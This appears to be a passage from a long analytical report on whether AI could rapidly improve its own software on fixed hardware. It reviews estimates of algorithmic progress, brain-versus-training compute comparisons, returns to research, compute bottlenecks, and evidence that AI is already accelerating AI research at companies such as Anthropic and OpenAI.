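Quantum computers can't compute anything that Turing machines can't, so any advantage they gave an AI would be in speed. A theorem proved in November 2026, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured in 2009, rules out one kind of enormous speedup. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with an unreleased Anthropic model.

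The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits, and how many times a computer has to consult the string to answer them. A quantum computer can consult many positions at once. If it can answer after consulting the string *T* times, an ordinary computer can answer for most strings after reading a number of bits no larger than some fixed power of *T*. The quantum computer may have a large advantage on such questions, but not an exponential one.

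The reason is that the quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree *d* of at most 2*T*. PSI's proof shows that unless this polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has an influence of roughly 1/*d*⁶ or more on its value. An ordinary computer can read that bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the unread bits hardly matter. It can then give the answer that the quantum computer would almost certainly have given.

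Aaronson stresses that the theorem leaves much unaffected. A quantum computer could still factor large numbers quickly, using a method Peter Shor found in 1994. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that Shor's method depends on a repeating pattern in the problem, which random strings almost never have. Even with random data, quantum computers can have an exponential advantage when the task is to find something rather than to answer yes or no. The theorem also limits only how often a computer consults the data, not how long it calculates.

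It also doesn't affect simulations of physics and chemistry, where quantum computers might help an AI discover new drugs and materials. The AI would not need quantum computers to improve its own software, since today's language models run on ordinary chips.

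## Estimating how much better software could use existing chips

Known physics and mathematics allow much better AI software, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement anyone could find. A doubter can accept every argument so far and still suspect that today's programs are close to the best that today's chips can run. If so, a software intelligence explosion would stall soon after it started, and people who predict a large one would be counting on improvements that don't exist.

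Nobody can directly measure how much better software could use existing chips, because nobody knows how well the best possible program would perform. Researchers estimate it by measuring how fast software has improved, to see whether the gains are running out, and by comparing AI with the human brain, to see whether the brain achieves more with less computation. Someone who doubts that an explosion will happen can accept the results of both methods.

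### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If a new method trains a model to the same score as an old one with a tenth of the compute, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. To measure progress over time, researchers can fix a score and track the least compute needed to reach it each year, or fix the compute and track how far the score rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress in both ways.

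The most widely used figure comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho, who also worked on the chip estimate described earlier, and other colleagues. They found that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that at three times a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The amount of computing a dollar buys grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

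Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with older parts in place of newer ones and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Published estimates for other inventions accounted for less than another factor of ten, which left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

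Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. Most of it came from the transformer, and much of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data.

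This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates the trend to fixed hardware. Part of the apparent stream of new algorithms may be one old invention that became more useful as companies bought more chips. A series of ever larger transformers gains about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against an LSTM, but nothing when measured against a plain transformer. This kind of growth would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing. A new design could still bring a large gain, though, because companies already train at a scale large enough to get its full advantage.

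Better data also count as software. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's published training recipe with every year's public text dataset, from 2019 to 2025. In their fairly small training runs, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or a little less than a doubling every year. AI researchers could presumably improve how companies filter text, but some of the gain came from collecting more of the web, which better thinking alone can't repeat indefinitely.

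These studies mostly cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and miss gains from later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

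The newest data show no sign that progress is running out. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't show that algorithms are improving seven times faster, because the loss also falls when a company uses more compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research and a lot of extra compute at about the same time.

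### Separating software from falling prices

A second kind of measurement tracks the cost of running a model instead of training it. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) explain the calculation in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. For five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, the group found the cheapest way to reach each score at different times over about three years. Mathematics became 16 to 19 times cheaper a year, and game-based puzzles 7 to 10 times cheaper.

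In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam with PhD-level science questions, cost 30 cents a question with o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. This 725-fold fall was much faster than average. The price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

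Epoch AI's figure includes every cause of lower prices, and the published summary does not divide it between software and hardware. It does say that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. If that compares rates of exponential decline, compute became cheaper by a factor of

13<sup>1/6</sup> ≈ 1.5

a year, which leaves about 8.5 for everything else. The remainder is still not all software. It also includes lower profit margins and, as one reader objected, AI companies' willingness to sell at a loss.

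Some of the remainder also comes from hardware. Chips have gained faster memory and better connections, which a count of operations doesn't include. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Hardware therefore improved by a further factor of nearly 1.8, which an analyst could easily mistake for better software.

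In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) go further in separating the causes. They find the price of a given benchmark result fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of competition, they look only at models that anyone may download and run, since rival providers have to sell these at close to cost. They then divide by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a drop of about threefold a year that they attribute to better algorithms.

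Leaked test questions can distort all these figures, because a model that saw a test during training may score well without being more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices and an ability scale based on ten benchmarks. Six of the ten showed signs of leakage. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated yearly improvement by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments. Zhu estimates that prices fall by 29% to 59% a year, compared with Epoch AI's 92%. Zhu's estimates are lower partly because they track prices across the whole market, whereas Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches each score.

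| What the estimate covers | Source | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold |
| Training compute, reconstructed from separate inventions | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold |
| Training compute in small runs, 2019–2025 | Patel and Han | 1.9-fold |
| Price of running a model, without hardware and competition | Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold |
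| Price of running a model, all causes | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold |

Some estimates are much higher. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how fast the cost of matching an earlier model's abilities falls, though one participant in the discussion thinks its estimate is too high. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. An AI trying to surpass every existing model would have no stronger model to learn from.

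Two- to threefold a year is therefore a reasonable summary of software progress. It shows that the gains were real and hadn't run out, but past progress can't show how much improvement is left.

### Comparing a training run with a childhood

The brain gives a rough idea of how much software could still improve. It learns to reason, speak and do science, so if it needs far less computation than an AI system to learn comparable things, better learning methods must be possible.

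Leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so the figure for a 2026 model has to be extrapolated. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. According to Epoch AI (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows 280-fold in three and a half years, which gives about 6 × 10²⁷ operations for a leading model in the autumn of 2026.

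A person turns 18 after about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, by then it has done

(5.7 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁵ = 5.7 × 10²³

operations, and the AI model has used about 10,000 times as many. The answer depends heavily on the figure for the brain. Cannell's figure is ten times lower than this one, and Sharma's is ten times higher.

| Brain's operations per second | Total by age 18 | AI model's compute as a multiple |
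|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 5.7 × 10²² | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.7 × 10²³ | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |

The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any child started learning. Including evolution's work would add little to the computation needed to run a good learning method, because the human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes and so can't give a child much ready-made knowledge. But finding that method may have taken an enormous amount of computation, and AI researchers might have to repeat part of the search.

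It also ignores how much more a language model knows. A model can discuss law, chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old can. If the model has learned as much as a hundred people, a fairer comparison would divide the middle figure by a hundred, which means the model used 100 times as much compute per person's worth of learning. But people can still do things that models can't. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's real work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's own capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

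Finally, nobody knows whether an operation in a neuron accomplishes as much as one on a chip. The brain's method might depend on having memory and computation in the same place, and GPUs mostly separate them, so the method could lose much of its advantage on a GPU.

### Forethought's estimate of the ceiling

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from the same comparison and then asks how far software could surpass the brain. It measures headroom in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Its estimate has two parts:

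1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Training "GPT-6" would take 10²⁹, if the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Software could therefore improve by five orders of magnitude just by learning as efficiently as a person.
2. A better learner than the brain could gain another four to ten. People spend little of their time on focused study, and much of what they learn from is of poor quality. Evolution also had to build brains from living cells, and it searched blindly.

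The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. If ability keeps rising with compute as it has so far, Forethought thinks this would be worth about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Conventional chips can improve by perhaps two more orders of magnitude.

The first part depends on an assumed figure of 10²⁹. Using the extrapolated figure of 6 × 10²⁷ instead shrinks the gap to human learning from five orders of magnitude to slightly less than four. The calculation also assumes that an operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain. The second part is even less certain. It gives sensible reasons to think that brains are not perfect learners, but no experiment has measured how much each one matters. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

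Forethought's other work allows for much smaller gains. In one of three scenarios it finds fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after only about three orders of magnitude of progress. At the recent pace of threefold a year, people would need about six years to make that much progress, and about 25 years to reach twelve orders of magnitude.

### Byrnes's undiscovered learning algorithm

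Forethought can reach its conclusion by adding up many ordinary improvements. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, which treats the brain as evidence that better algorithms exist, instead relies on a single discovery that nobody has made. His argument is therefore the best test of the objection that an explosion needs an unknown next step.

Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that brains have and language models lack. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but, in his view, limits them to roughly what humans already know. He thinks a brain-like AI would work things out for itself, and compares it to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a good human player but very little more to become much stronger.

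He expects such an AI to need a thousand times less training compute than language models used in 2022, and to run on something like one gaming GPU. He thinks that once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take zero to thirty person-years of further research, and at most about two years. This would be a fast takeoff, but mostly not a software intelligence explosion, because people could make the crucial discovery. Self-improving AI would only shorten the last part.

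Byrnes's main evidence that the algorithm exists is the cortex, which is still unexplained. His case is also supported by the fact that learning methods can differ greatly in how performance improves with compute, as the transformer and the LSTM do. He adds that neuroscientists have published some 100,000 papers about the brain's details, which engineers could quickly use to fill in the rest once somebody understood the main idea.

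Critics mostly doubt that anyone will find the algorithm soon. One commenter argues that neuroscientists still haven't found it, though their field is old, so even if language models fail, nothing suggests that a replacement is five or ten years away. Another replies that researchers could not previously afford to test such ideas. This commenter estimates that a training run with as much computation as a human lifetime now costs roughly $200,000, and the price will probably fall much further. Lower costs will probably lead to more attempts, though all of them may fail.

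Others question whether the algorithm would be such an improvement. Several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which may mean that most gains come from scale regardless of design. Byrnes's defenders can answer that those alternatives all learn in broadly the same way, so they may share a weakness that the brain avoids. Another critic objects that the algorithm would need too much memory. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing each in a single byte would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming GPU holds. Byrnes could therefore be right about the algorithm but have badly underestimated the hardware it needs.

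Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are evidence against that forecast. They also weaken his claim that language models have a low ceiling, but they don't show whether the brain uses a better method.

Byrnes's version of the argument depends most on an unknown discovery. But if the brain works by ordinary computation, neurons already run the missing algorithm, so the comparison with faster-than-light travel fails even for this version. His argument isn't circular either, since a sceptic about takeoff can agree that the cortex uses an unknown learning method. Its weak premises are that this method is simple, that somebody will find it soon, and that it will run well on a cheap chip.

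### "How do you know how much scope there is?"

A critic can put this question to both Byrnes and Forethought. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that "we will probably reach the limits of algorithms", though it acknowledges that a 2020 OpenAI analysis found no levelling off. The prediction must be right eventually, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. One of them is the best, and progress has to slow as software approaches it.

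Forethought's researchers accept this and say it is very hard to determine how high the limit is. Their best reply is that they see no good reason to expect it to be just above the first AI systems that can automate AI research. Those systems would roughly match human researchers, and human ability is the level evolution had reached when people started building computers. It would be a surprising coincidence if the best program for today's chips could do no better than that.

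The coincidence argument makes a very low ceiling unlikely, but it doesn't give an estimate of how high the ceiling is. It also leaves out the headroom that people will use up before AI takes over the research. If that happens in five years and software improves threefold each year until then, the total improvement will be 243-fold, and that gain won't be available to an explosion.

The worked example's three estimates, based on the human brain, suggest that software could become 1,000 to 100,000 times as efficient, though this range is very uncertain. If a model's broad knowledge is worth a hundred human educations, the range falls to between 10 and 1,000 times. Larger gains would require AI to learn more efficiently than people, which is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it. The evidence therefore supports substantial room for improvement much better than it supports a gain of twelve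 orders of magnitude. How quickly AI could achieve even a thousandfold improvement depends on whether each gain speeds up the next.

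## Testing whether improvement would speed itself up on fixed hardware

In an explosion, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before, even though researchers find the easiest improvements first. Room for improvement alone doesn't produce this acceleration. If software could still become a thousand times as efficient, that would be about ten doublings, which would take a decade at a steady rate of one a year.

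### The growth condition

Two effects pull in opposite directions. A company with more efficient software can run more automated researchers on the same chips, so research speeds up. But good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last. The returns to research, *r*, measure how quickly they get harder. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *A* is software efficiency and *R* is that total, then

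*A* ∝ *R*<sup>*r*</sup>

To double *A*, researchers have to multiply *R* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. Once AI does all the research, however, doubling *A* also doubles the research that the same chips can do in a month. Each doubling therefore takes

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>(1 − *r*)/*r*</sup>

times as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

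| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 3 weeks | 26 months |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1. In the general form of Yudkowsky's 2008 growth equation, the exponent *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, so *p* is greater than 1 exactly when *r* is. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't show which row of the table is right, because even when *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more research than the last.

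Progress could also be fast for a while without accelerating. If the first doubling took one month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as efficient in ten months and then improve much more slowly.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from past research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, the typical family of algorithms improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, though they warn that the assumptions behind it are questionable.

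Most of their other figures come from Epoch AI, which used the number of image recognition researchers to represent research effort in that field.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these. They then raise the estimate because these figures leave out some of the progress. Including the combined effect of better training and better use of the finished model might double *r*, and including completely new abilities might double it again. Their best guess for *r* is therefore 1 to 4.

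Holding hardware fixed brings the estimate back down. Companies bought more chips throughout the period these figures cover, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from running more and larger experiments. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time they reached a new scale, and those would run out if the scale stopped growing. Eth and Davidson lower their range to roughly 0.5 to 2. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while at 2 it takes about 29% less time. They call a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely", but the size of each adjustment is a judgement, and the final range includes values both above and below 1.

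Eth and Davidson also expect the pace of progress to jump when AI first takes over all the research, whatever the value of *r*, because the chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They guess that the time needed to double software efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two. After that jump, progress would keep accelerating only if *r* were above 1.

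Other researchers have replied that the debate needs experiments, because both the data and the equation are weak. Counting papers about language models leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as a widely used design feature from image recognition. If the uncounted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true *r* is higher than the estimate. The equation originally described whole economies, in which research grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested whether it still holds when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold.

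These critics made a rough estimate of their own from OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in 2022. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field grew threefold. Converting these into continuous growth rates, and giving compute two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, yields

*r* ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

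That is almost exactly the dividing line. But if compute contributes two-thirds of research and only the amount of thinking can grow, a third of this return remains. *r* then falls to about 0.3, which rules out an explosion. The answer therefore depends much more on the role of compute than on the initial estimate of *r*.

### The time it takes to train a new model

Taken literally, an *r* of 1.5 would make software infinitely efficient after 29 months, because the doublings get shorter so quickly. A real AI system can't pass on its improvements continuously, because many of them take effect only once a new model has been trained, which takes about three months for a leading model. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time.

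If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, because only so many generations fit into a year and each one adds a finite amount. Progress can still accelerate if each generation adds more than the last.

A fixed delay might matter little. Suppose *r* is still 1.5 and research starts at the same pace as before, but each generation of AI works for exactly three months before a better one replaces it. Software becomes 6.5 times as efficient after a year, about 230 times after two years, and about 1,100 times after 27 months. With the three-month cycle, efficiency no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but a thousandfold improvement is hardly delayed.

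The example assumes that three months is always long enough to use all the extra researchers. The generation that passes a thousandfold gain has to be 4.7 times as efficient as the one before it. This may be impossible in three months if some experiments can't start until others have finished, however many researchers there are.

Growth could in theory become infinite if the generation time kept shrinking quickly enough. If the first generation took a month and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would take only two months. If they instead took a month, half a month, a third of a month and so on, the total time would grow without limit. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for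 improving the model.

Forethought doubts that this could continue for long. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but those rewrites would probably soon stop helping if the model itself didn't change. More plausibly, AI would shorten the generation time to some minimum, after which progress would continue at a fast but steady percentage rate and finally level off. The middle stage could still be dramatic. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

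### Whether thinking can replace compute

AI research takes both thinking and compute. A company short of chips can plan its experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models and stop unpromising runs early. A compute bottleneck arises if these measures stop helping, because experiments still need compute to run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the trade-off with a standard equation from economics:

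*F* = [*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

*F* is the effective amount of research, *K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is the amount of thinking by people or AI, and *γ* is the weight on compute. The important number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking and compute can replace each other. Suppose *K*, *L* and *F* all start at 1, and compute and thinking have equal weight. Suppose a company then gets a million times as much thinking from the same chips.

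| *σ* | Effective research with a million times as much thinking |
|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 times as much |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much |
| 0.5 | Just under twice as much |

If *σ* is above 1, thinking can replace compute well enough for an explosion, provided the returns to research are also high enough. If *σ* is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research, and an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

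They estimate *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If companies respond to a 1% change in relative prices by raising compute per employee by more than 1%, *σ* is above 1. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year.

The first version of the analysis treats all research compute alike and gives a *σ* of 2.58. At that value, thinking replaces compute easily, so an explosion is possible. The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading model. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would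 mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of their training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu concede that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line, when they calculate compute prices differently.

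The two versions do show that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that better software makes experiments need less compute. If it allowed a laptop to train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

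The reply is that better software also increases the effective size of the leading models. If an improvement makes every training run ten times as efficient, a company can train a model equivalent to one ten times as large, and testing ideas at that new level takes as many chips as before. Small tests can also be misleading. They would have understated the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design, because that advantage grew with scale. Automated researchers could get around this if they kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. A fixed advantage in prediction would give them more useful experiments only once.

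### Lambert and Greenblatt on automated researchers

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, have argued about the same problem in more practical terms. They were debating *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, AI first becomes better than people at programming, which makes AI research five times as fast. It then surpasses the best human researchers at every part of the job, and progress becomes 25 times as fast.

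Lambert doubts that automation would bring such large gains. Machine learning research is messy, and programming is only part of it, so an AI that writes code quickly won't necessarily know which experiment is worth running. He also thinks companies are too short of compute to give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of it, and he expects diminishing returns.

Greenblatt accepts much of the point about programming, and guesses that AI programming would make research only about three times as fast. But he answers that the larger gains in the scenario come from AI that is better at research as a whole, including the messy parts. He thinks people without AI help would need roughly three to ten years to get from an outstanding AI programmer to an outstanding AI researcher if their compute didn't grow. He notes that the field took only about a decade to get from AlexNet, a 2012 image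 recognition system, to GPT-4. As he acknowledges, much of that progress came from larger computers, so the comparison supports his estimate less than it seems to.

Greenblatt replies to the concern about scarce compute that successful automated researchers would free up at least as much compute as they use. If they halved the compute needed to run a model, a company could serve the same customers with half the chips and use the rest for research. This is right if the researchers make fast progress, but Lambert questions whether they would. Greenblatt concedes that companies are currently reluctant to put all their compute into research, and that this is some evidence that the returns are modest.

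The scenario already assumes a severe bottleneck. In it, a fifth of a company's compute could run 200,000 copies of the AI researcher at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about eight million workers, yet together they make progress only 25 times as fast. To refute the scenario, Lambert would therefore have to show that the returns to extra researchers diminish even faster than it assumes, not just that they diminish.

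Greenblatt holds a more moderate view than the argument suggests. He expects software and hardware to both contribute, and thinks an explosion driven mostly by software is quite plausible but would take somewhat longer than one in which companies also keep adding chips quickly.

### Whether training loss has started to fall faster

At the end of 2025, a sceptic could still say that no acceleration had appeared. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) includes a chart of training loss from 2012 to 2025 with no bend in it. But El Louadi calculated the line labelled "observed" from the growth of training compute and a scaling law published in 2020, not from measured losses, so it would have looked equally smooth if AI had been speeding up its own development.

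A second chart shows that spending on AI research grew from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because models were approaching MMLU's maximum score of 100. El Louadi's better argument is that people had come up with every major design advance of the previous three years, and that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after one or two rounds. That was a reasonable argument against anyone who thought the explosion had already begun.

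Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Steady growth in compute wouldn't normally do this, because under the usual scaling laws each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. But a sudden catch-up in compute could, and the timing fits the forum user gw's explanation that OpenAI was making up for two years of stalled pretraining. The bend coincides with an OpenAI model code-named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI's next big advance came about five or six months later, which is enough time for a very large training run of three or four months.

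Better software probably played a part too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, who says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be "one very large component" of the recent acceleration in AI research. But efficient methods that people discovered between 2024 and 2026 would lower the loss just as much as methods discovered by AI. We can't tell from the loss curve alone who did the research, or how much of the fall OpenAI would have achieved with the chips it had in 2025.

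In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, but noted that loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A software explosion could therefore happen mostly in that stage and barely show in the loss.

### How much research AI already does

The share of research that AI does can make its effect on progress look larger than it is. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. The amount of code AI helps produce can also overstate its effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that this implies its researchers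 were more than twice as productive, a large gain but far less than eightfold.

The most thorough outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, records of compute and staff, and results from released and unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

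The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

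*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of forum posts begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be explained by the same improvement in training, arriving a year later.

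Measurements by Epoch AI support the first half of this account. Three of its four measures of AI ability accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. METR's team partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI help probably played a larger role in late 2025. But the team had internal data that nostalgebraist lacked, and it attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. A better training method would bring a one-time gain, whereas AI assistance could keep growing, so the next year or two of data should help distinguish the two explanations.

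Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress that is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that is plausibly caused by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

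A single doubling of research speed doesn't show whether the speed-up would compound, which is what *r* was meant to measure. Even if *r* is 0.7, research speeds up while AI takes over more of the work, just as it would if a company hired thousands of people, but the speed-up would fade after AI had taken over everything. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it was studying a company that was still adding compute. The measurements are therefore good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but they provide very little evidence about how long that would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

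Better data of the same kind might not be enough either. Forethought points out that growth over a limited period can't prove that a process will become infinite, because its later behaviour may differ. Suppose an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continued, ability would not become infinite in finite time.

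A company could test the compute bottleneck directly by randomly assigning different amounts of compute to similar research teams and measuring how much each team improved the software. If teams with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many improvements, and those improvements also worked in large models, an explosion on fixed hardware would become much more plausible. Patel and Han ran a small, related experiment comparing the gains from better data and better models. But their training runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, hundreds of millions of times fewer than a leading model probably needs. Only a few companies have enough chips to run such tests at full scale, and they would have to divert those chips from training their next model.

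## Separating discoveries made by reasoning from those that need experiments and factories

The evidence that AI could accelerate its own development comes from work that people and machines do on computers. In many stories about a fast takeoff, the resulting AI also soon invents radical physical technology, such as microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. That prediction needs its own evidence, because an AI could become vastly superhuman and still have to wait years for laboratories and factories.

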